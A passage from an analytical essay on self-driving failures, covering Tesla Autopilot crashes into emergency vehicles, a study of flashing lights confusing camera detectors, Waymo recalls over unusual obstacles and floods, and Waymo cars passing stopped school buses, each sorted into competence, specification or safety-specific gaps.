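Radar cannot be the whole explanation, though. Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA saw the same pattern of crashes across all of Tesla's hardware versions.

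A camera-based detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold. The detector learns from labelled pictures, which mostly show ordinary vehicles in ordinary positions, so a fire engine parked diagonally across a lane is harder to detect. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) points out that a widely used collection of 100,000 driving images has no pictures of emergency lights flashing at night, although about 27,500 of them show night scenes. Tesla trains on its own data, which may not have the same gap.

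### Detectors under flashing lights

Feldman's team, from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, tested whether emergency lights can keep software from detecting a vehicle. They mounted the lights on ordinary cars and filmed the cars with the cameras of seven driver assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. Then they ran four popular detection programs on the footage.

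In one test, the Tesla's camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with the emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them flashing red and blue. With the lights off, all four detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, three of the four alternated between high scores and scores below 0.4. In the pair of frames that differed most, one detector scored the car at 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. The light scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. In another test, the lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate.

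The colour of the lights and the darkness of the scene both affected detection. Under red and blue lights, a detector called Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames, but blue lights alone barely affected its scores. Feldman and colleagues also filmed a car at 15-minute intervals as night fell. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Adding tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not help.

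These experiments used Tesla's camera but not its detection software, which is private. The flicker also seems too brief to explain the crashes alone. At 1.3 flashes a second, an 8-second approach includes about ten flashes, and the detector would usually recover the car between them. The flicker could still delay a system that must detect an object steadily before it brakes. Uber's software lost time in a similar way because it discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label.

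The team's attempts to fix the detectors suggest that a shortage of examples explains some of the weakness. They added artificial flashing lights to the 27,500 night images, retrained the detectors and tested them on real videos of emergency vehicles. Retraining raised Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.63 to 0.80, and a filter that removes glare added only another 0.01. Retraining raised a second detector, YOLOv3, only from 0.50 to 0.54, but adding the filter brought it to 0.71. A third, SSD, got worse with retraining alone.

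### Were emergency vehicles a special weakness?

NHTSA counted 143 frontal crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. The 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles happened in the same period, so they make up at most 11% of that total. If flashing lights were the main problem, that share should be more than half. NHTSA later dropped one of the original 11 crashes, in Laguna Beach, from its list because the vehicle the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with its lights off.

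The frontal category includes more than crashes into stopped objects. NHTSA describes a fatal crash in which a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and a crash in which a Tesla seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The published categories don't separate moving hazards from stationary ones, but they do show that Autopilot had trouble with more than emergency vehicles.

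Emergency vehicles could still have been harder for Autopilot than other obstacles. Whether they were depends on how often Teslas approached each kind, which nobody has published. If emergency and maintenance vehicles were, for example, 2% of the hazards that Teslas approached, an 11% share of the crashes would mean that an encounter with one was about six times as likely to end in a crash as an encounter with any other hazard. But 11% may be too high, because hitting a police car almost always leads to a police report, and NHTSA was looking specifically for such crashes.

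Emergency vehicles were probably the most visible instance of a general weakness, perhaps made worse by their lights at night. Tesla apparently thought the lights mattered, because by October 2021 it had issued software updates to detect them better in the dark. In January 2022, another Tesla, which may or may not have had the updates, crashed at a similar scene in Desert Center, California.

### The human in the driver's seat

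A crash under driver assistance usually requires two failures, because the system has to miss the hazard and the human has to miss it too. If the system fails *f* times and the human fails to rescue it in a share *m* of those cases, then

crashes = *f* × *m*.

Crash records give only the product of *f* and *m*. Sixteen crashes could result from 32 system failures if drivers missed half of them, or from 1,600 if drivers missed 1%. People also tend to watch less closely as a system becomes more reliable, so *m* can rise while *f* falls. This makes it very hard to work out from crash counts how well the software itself generalizes.

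NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The name "Autopilot" contributed to this gap. NHTSA also called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on driver attention with a system that was easy to use almost anywhere. Rival systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed lane centering by themselves, but Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched Autosteer off. The NTSB had similarly found the driver overly reliant on Autopilot in the earliest crash on the list, in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, according to Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*.

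Sometimes the driver causes the crash. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla killed a woman inside her Texas home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

The number of crashes is uncertain because Tesla's cars generally send crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys. NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police.

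On the available evidence, the typical crash into an emergency vehicle reflected a competence gap. The late warnings suggest that the car detected the hazard only when it was too close to avoid. Without the detection logs, we can't rule out that some cars detected it earlier and did nothing, which might make those crashes safety-specific failures. The crashes also partly reflected a specification gap, since Tesla had left the driver mainly responsible for spotting obstacles.

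### The recall and the newer software

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse, and sent out an update with more effective warnings and clearer signs of which features were on. Because the update was aimed at the driver's attention, it provides no evidence on whether Tesla could easily have fixed the detection of stopped vehicles.

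It is also unclear how well the remedy worked. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a query into the recall the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also tested cars with the camera obscured and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the new software, based on figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query appears to still be open.

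Two later investigations concern FSD. One began in October 2024 and covers crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras alone and has software meant to detect when their view is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an improvement the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, but by Tesla's own analysis the change might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

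These look like clear competence gaps. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter that July, it asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

The other investigation, opened in October 2025, is more relevant to whether safety generalizes worse than skill. NHTSA had collected 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people. Running a red light could be a safety-specific failure only if the car recognized the light as red. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency wants to assess both whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether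 it responds to them appropriately.

Tesla's answers may not become public. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where the Tesla itself was stopped in a live lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. Hill and Parkinson (November 2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records, which were also partly redacted.

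## Unusual obstacles: Waymo's recalls over towed trucks, poles, gates and floods

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so their failures are better evidence about the software than the Tesla crashes are. Between 2024 and 2026 Waymo filed four recalls over unusual obstacles: a pickup under tow, a utility pole, chains and gates, and flooded lanes. In at least three of the four recalls, the software had detected the obstacle. It predicted the pickup's movement wrongly, gave the pole too low a damage score, and slowed for the flood without stopping.

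Waymo's defect reports to NHTSA give these figures:

| Obstacle | Filed | Vehicles | Events described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup under tow | February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions | New software |
| Utility pole | June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | New software and map |
| Chains and gates | May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software |
| Flooded lanes | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car entered flood water | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |

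None of these events injured anyone. The vehicle counts cover every car with the affected system, so they rose mostly because Waymo's fleet grew. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, which press reports rounded to "more than 3,500" (FOX Weather, *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*) and "nearly 4,000" (the Atlanta newspaper AJC, 2026).

Waymo has issued other recalls besides these four. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns stopped school buses, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports two more from November 2026.

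### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup was angled partly into the next lane to the right. The front left corner of a Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only a little faster than the pickup.

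Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the cars may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. According to the report, the error could occur only when the towed vehicle's rearmost wheels were turned well to one side, which kept the vehicle at an angle to the tow truck.

Some geometry shows why this could confuse a prediction program. A pickup towed backwards by its rear end rolls on its front wheels, which are the ones that steer. If those wheels are turned by an angle *δ*, then on a straight road the whole body settles at about the same angle to the direction of travel, because only then can the wheels roll freely. The trailing end sits off to one side by

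offset = *L* × sin *δ*,

where *L* is the distance from the hitch to the front axle. With *L* at 4 metres and *δ* at 15 degrees, the offset is about a metre, enough to put part of the pickup in the next lane.

Prediction programs often assume that a vehicle moves roughly along the line of its body, since wheels resist sliding sideways. This is nearly always right for ordinary traffic, but for the pickup it would have been wrong by *δ* the whole time. At 10 m/s (22 mph), a 15-degree error puts the predicted position more than 5 metres to the side after two seconds, more than a lane's width.

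The pickup's hitched end was in the turn lane and its trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane, so a path along its body would have led left, out of the car's way. A program that predicted this path would have kept forecasting that the lane was about to clear. Waymo left the "cause" field of its report blank, so this explanation is only a guess, but it fits a statement quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, in which Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

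On this account, the failure was a competence gap, because the software detected the pickup but predicted its movement incorrectly. The second collision adds little evidence, because both cars met the same scene, presumably with the same software flaw. A second human driver might have judged the scene differently from the first.

It is still a little odd that the cars got close enough to touch the pickup. A prediction program makes a new forecast many times a second, so if the forecasts kept failing, the system could in principle have detected the errors and stayed farther away. Waymo does not describe any such check in either the old software or the update.

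Waymo began installing the update nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. Its report includes no test results. Waymo calls the situation "exceptionally rare". If so, this fix, like Cruise's, is hard to confirm on the road. If the old software caused one such collision a year on average, the fleet would have a 37% chance of a year without one even without the update.

### The utility pole and its damage score

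On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The passenger it was there to pick up heard the crash, according to The Drive (2024).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
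2. The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The second condition shows that the car detected the pole in some form, because software cannot score an object it has not registered. Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate because roads are full of things it can safely touch, such as leaves and plastic bags, and it would hardly get anywhere if it stopped for all of them.

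A planner commonly uses such estimates by giving each possible path a cost and choosing the cheapest. In simplified form,

cost = delay + discomfort + (chance of contact × damage).

Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to giving up a good place to pull over and 10,000 to hitting a pole. Even a 1% chance of hitting the pole then adds 100, so the car keeps clear. If the software instead gives the pole a penalty of 1, as it might a plastic bag, even a guaranteed collision adds less than giving up the spot, and the car drives into the pole. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner is surely more complicated.) In this example, the steering and arithmetic work correctly, and the crash is caused entirely by the wrong penalty.

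Setting every score high would avoid this error but bring back the false alarms that Uber and Tesla tried to prevent.

The first and fourth conditions may explain why nobody caught the error earlier. Most poles stand behind a kerb. If the map marks the kerb as a hard edge, the car stays on its side of the kerb whatever the pole's damage score. A parked car or a fence beside the pole can also keep the car away. So Waymo's cars could have passed a huge number of poles safely without the damage score mattering.

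Avoiding poles and staying inside the kerb look identical until a pole stands in the roadway, much like seeking the coin and running to the right in Langosco and colleagues' video game. This makes the third of the four questions, whether the system meets the same requirement in routine cases, harder to answer than it seems. The cars routinely avoided poles, but perhaps not because they treated poles as dangerous. A simulator test could distinguish the two behaviours by moving a pole from the kerb into the roadway, which can't be done with traffic records.

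How to classify the failure depends on where the low score came from:

- Engineers may have set the score for poles too low. That would be a specification gap, since they would have ranked avoiding a pole wrongly against finishing the manoeuvre.
- The software may have mistaken the pole for something flimsy. That would be a competence gap, and it remains possible because the perception system assigned the score.
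- A neural network may have learned to estimate damage well for familiar objects and then gone wrong on a pole in an alley. That would come closest to a safety-specific failure, although one could also say that knowing a pole is hard is part of knowing how to drive.

Press accounts give slightly more support to the first explanation. The Drive describes the update as giving telephone poles a higher damage score, and The Robot Report describes it as correcting an error in the score. Neither explains how the error arose. If the first explanation is right, better cameras would not have prevented the crash. That would fit Ngo and colleagues' warning about a biased model of what counts as good.

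Waymo released new software eight days after the crash, and by 6 June every affected car had both the software and a corrected map. The map now includes hard edges near poles, which protect a car wherever the map is accurate, even if the damage score is still wrong. The software change should also help where the map has gaps. Because Waymo made both changes at once, a clean record since then would not show whether the damage score is now right.

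### Chains and gates

NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo on 13 May 2024, citing incidents that included collisions with gates and chains. Ten days later it sent the company a list of seven such collisions, the first from December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the evaluation began.

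Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) explains the collisions much more vaguely than the two earlier reports do. It attributes them to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". That description covers nearly every step from sensing to braking, and the collisions may well have had different causes.

A chain is hard to detect because it is so thin. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, and a horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. A beam is certain to hit the chain on every sweep only within about 11 metres. A car doing 10 mph could stop easily in that distance, but one doing 25 mph would need about 12.5 metres even with fairly hard braking (5 m/s²). Real chains sag, and cameras may pick them up sooner, so this is only a rough estimate.

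A gate is easier to detect than a chain but can be harder to interpret. It may be open when a mapping car passes and shut a week later, and a system could also wrongly expect it to open. The software could give either obstacle too low a damage score, as it did with the pole. Failing to detect a chain would be a competence gap, while detecting a gate and scoring it too low would raise the same three possibilities as the pole. Waymo gives no breakdown of the 16 collisions, so we can't count them for either side of the dispute about safety and skill.

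These collisions do offer a better chance to test a repair. Waymo finished installing the new software on 26 December 2024 and says it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, without giving a rate. There had been sixteen in two years, or about eight a year. If that rate had not changed, Waymo should have had about three more between the end of the rollout and its report of 12 May 2025, with about a 5% chance of having none. The report lists none from those months, which is mildly encouraging, but Waymo does not say what date its count runs to. The last listed collision happened during the rollout, and Waymo does not say which version of the software that car was running.

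### Flooded lanes

Of the four recalls, the one over flooding is the best candidate for a safety-specific failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026), but the recall report does not include this.

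The stated defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane. Slowing removes little of the danger unless the car then stops, because deep moving water can carry off a slow car as well as a fast one. Slowing is a sensible response to many other hazards, because it gives the car more time to react and makes a collision less harmful. It is also right for shallow puddles, which account for most water on roads.

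The condition for entering water has the same form as the condition for driving on after a collision in the Cruise case. The car should enter only if the chance that the water is impassable is smaller than the harm of stopping divided by the harm of being swept away. Stopping does more harm on a 40 mph road than on a quiet street, because traffic may hit the car from behind, which might explain why the defect involved faster roads. If the designers deliberately made the software less likely to stop on those roads, the failure was a specification gap.

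The failure counts as safety-specific only if the designers required the car to stop for such water on any road and the car routinely does so elsewhere. Judging by Waymo's wording, its cars may stop on slower roads, but Waymo does not state this in the report, and the cause field is blank. It is also unclear how much confidence the software assigned to the water being too deep. A camera or lidar detects mainly the surface, so the car may have detected water without being able to judge its depth. In that case, the failure would be partly a competence gap.

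On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. This immediate remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, notes that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

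The restrictions failed within a month. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One empty car got stuck in a flooded road, and Waymo told AJC that "a handful" of others had been delayed. AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen's Waymo got stuck three times. It pulled over for safety into a flooded car park, and later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Then it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, while other cars passed more easily in the shallower one. Knudsen understood that a remote worker had reversed the car out of the water, but Waymo later told AJC that its staff can only suggest manoeuvres.

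Waymo's interim remedy only tried to keep cars away from floods, so The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* is misleading when it describes these events as the failure of a software patch. The remedy depended partly on weather warnings, and Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta began before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood advisory. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

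Knudsen's account also suggests that the flood failures were not all of one kind. The San Antonio car slowed because it had detected the water, but Knudsen's entered a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it had not detected the water or had taken it for a puddle. If so, this was a competence gap. Waymo said it would improve its cars' ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods, which implies that detection needed work too.

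Waymo halted service in five cities after the storms, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The pause in Atlanta lasted a week.

In San Francisco that November, the cars made the opposite error. On 18 November, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Other drivers had to go through deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026). One passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times.

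These stops show that Waymo's cars could stop for flood water, at least on city streets seven months after the San Antonio accident. The cars may have been running newer software by then, so the stops don't establish how they behaved in April. The stops also illustrate a problem with Millidge's suggestion that a system in doubt can safely assume the worst. A car that stops for every flooded lane avoids being swept away, but it can trap its passenger and push other drivers into deeper water. To handle floods well, a car has to judge the water's depth, and a general rule to slow down or stop can't replace that judgment.

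Waymo suspended service for the rest of that day. It agreed to pause again the following Monday before more rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

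## Waymo cars and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, about 25 times in the 2025–26 school year, though they hit nobody. Flooded lanes are rare and their depth is hard for a car to judge, but a stopped bus ought to be much easier to handle. It is bright yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side, and every US state requires drivers to stop for it on an undivided two-lane road.

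The public records suggest that several different failures led to these violations, although they look like skilful driving with one safety rule missing. One missing rule would support the view that safety generalizes less well than skill, but in some cases Waymo's software ranked two requirements wrongly, and in at least one a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. In many others, nobody outside Waymo and the federal agencies can tell what the car had detected.

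### From Atlanta to the recall

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then steered around the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove the length of its left side, passing the bus's crossing arm, near the children, and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

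The news prompted the Austin school district to search its footage. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. No bus driver had reported a problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had recorded violations since the first week of classes in August.

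Waymo began installing a software update on 5 November and wrote to Austin ISD that day to say updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They had counted 19 violations since the start of term, about 1.5 a week, including five since Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

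Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than the district suggested, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The 19 videos run only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November.

On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

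### The rule against blocking buses

In its recall report, Waymo describes a conflict between two requirements. A car should stay put while a school bus has its signals on, but it should also keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The failure went like this:

1. A Waymo car slowed or stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles nearby intended to do, and the system determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
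3. The system put getting out of the way ahead of staying put, so the car moved off before the bus had ended its signals.

Waymo's cars had avoided blocking priority vehicles for some time without this problem. Waymo says the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, when a car met a stopped school bus, the system sometimes determined that the car was in a priority vehicle's way.

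A simple model shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. Let *q* be the system's estimate of the chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle, *I* the penalty for blocking one, and *V* the penalty for passing a school bus with its signals on. The car moves off if

*q* × *I* > *V*, or in other words *q* > *V* / *I*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *V* / *I* is 0.6. If the old software typically put *q* at 0.2 beside a stopped bus, the car stayed stopped. If the new software put it at 0.7, the same planner would drive on. If *V* is larger than *I*, no value of *q* can make the car move. The ranking could therefore have been wrong for years without causing trouble while *q* stayed low, just as the Phoenix utility pole's low damage score made no difference when a mapped kerb kept cars away from it.

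After Waymo's update, the system no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stationary for an active school bus. That makes the defect mainly a specification gap, with an underlying competence gap because the system wrongly judged that it was in the way. As Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a bus that is loading children will not move until it has closed its door and turned off its signals.

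The school bus case is still the closest so far to a safety-specific failure. The car registered the bus, began to obey the law, and then drove off competently when it should have stayed. The planner also faced something like a distribution shift, because it began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before. Whether the failure was safety-specific depends on where the ranking of the two requirements came from. If engineers wrote it, they made a mistake in the specification. If a neural network had learned to weigh the requirements and did so correctly until its inputs changed, the failure would be safety-specific. Waymo says the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which fits either possibility.

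The explanation also covers only some of the incidents. Waymo tied 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. The earliest came before most cars had the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so some of those may predate the release too.

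### Violations after the update

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car got the update, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Early that month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists further violations on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. In one of these violations, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed the road.

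The district's total reached 24 by mid-January, and by 9 March the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The update seems to have helped, because violations in Austin fell from 19 in the first 13 weeks of term to six in the next 16 weeks. Part of that drop must come from the school holidays, and later software changes may also have contributed.

NHTSA's figures look worse for Waymo. On 6 November 2026 the agency closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but it has kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the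 Software Fix* (2026)). Only about a quarter of the incidents the Austin district recorded came after that date, so NHTSA must know of many that the district did not record, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own logs.

A recall query does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is mildly reassuring, but it partly reflects limited monitoring. Few buses outside Austin may have cameras like Austin's, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

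### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The best-documented incident after the update happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB published a preliminary account based on video, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. A bus had stopped in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop for it.

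Three human drivers then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver went past in the eastbound lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

Until a human answered its request for help, the car did what Beren Millidge recommends for a judge in doubt. It defaulted to the worst case and stopped, which four human drivers did not do. The software may have had trouble recognizing the signals, but stopping made up for that until the human who responded gave the wrong answer. The November update could not have prevented this, because it concerned cars that moved to avoid blocking another vehicle.

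There is also a design question about how much weight one answer should carry. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 70%. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" for 5% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the rest. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.11.

With these made-up numbers, an 11% chance of passing an active school bus is far too high when the car could wait another minute, so it should keep waiting or request a second agent's answer. The NTSB does not describe how confident Waymo's software was or how the software used the agent's answer, and it has not explained why the agent was wrong.

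In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria the car or the remote agent uses to decide whether the car may proceed. The NTSB is still investigating the January incident and the others in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the investigation to take 12 to 24 months, so the final report may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

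### The cars that never stopped

Koopman mainly objects that the recall report does not match the videos. In them, many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, and one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Those that stopped and then drove on generally did not move in a way that would have cleared the bus's path. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's buses, similarly told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all.

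These cars may have failed to recognize the signals, which would be a competence gap. Waymo gave this kind of explanation for the Atlanta incident, telling Reuters, in a statement quoted by The Autopian, that the car approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign "were not visible". That might explain how the manoeuvre began, but the car then drove past the extended stop arm, which should have been in view of its cameras by then. The data collection in December, which Waymo said concerned "various light patterns and conditions", also suggests a recognition problem, as does the question the car sent to Michigan. Flashing lights can also disrupt detection software, as Feldman's team found with emergency vehicles, although Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras.

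Another possibility is that Waymo's cars have learned bad habits from human drivers. In late 2025 Waymo was trying to make them more "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would now cross a double line to get around it, because drivers also have a duty not to obstruct traffic. Going around a stopped school bus is almost the same manoeuvre. If a network learned from human driving to pass large stopped vehicles but learned the exception for school buses less well, its skill would have generalized further than its safety.

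In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects the incidents are linked to a shift from separate modules with explicit safety rules to end-to-end learning. Koopman had predicted that end-to-end systems would do better in normal traffic but be "unruly" when engineers tried to fix rare cases, and he thinks the school bus incidents might be an example. Cars encounter stop signs on buses far less often than stop signs on posts, and the two have different meanings.

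However, the evidence for imitation is circumstantial. Waymo says it uses a mixture of methods, and both critics are inferring its architecture from outside the company. Most drivers stop for school buses, so copying them should teach a car to stop nearly every time. On East Oltorf Street, the Waymo car stayed stopped while four drivers went past, and it moved only after the agent answered.

Some of the cars that never stopped may still have had a safety-specific failure. Waymo knows about the requirement, and its cars often meet it. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that they safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. But such frequent encounters make the incidents an odd test of generalization, because the situation is familiar. To support the claim that safety generalizes worse, the failures would have to cluster in unusual versions of the scene, such as an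 approach from a side street or a bus with an uncommon pattern of lights.

Waymo's logs could show whether poor recognition explains the incidents. In December, NHTSA requested video of each incident, the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and a brief explanation of the system's decisions. If a log shows that the software labelled the stop arm as extended and still planned to drive past, poor recognition would not explain that incident.

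### The Santa Monica collision

Eleven days after the East Oltorf Street incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queued in the opposite lane and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

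Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The car stayed where it was until a remote agent, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb, unlike the Cruise car that drove on with a woman underneath it.

The car reacted quickly here with very little time, whereas other Waymos responded wrongly to school buses that had been signalling for up to a minute. We would expect something like this pattern from Yudkowsky's remark about reality hitting back, and no other requirement competes with braking for a child. But one collision is very weak evidence for a pattern.

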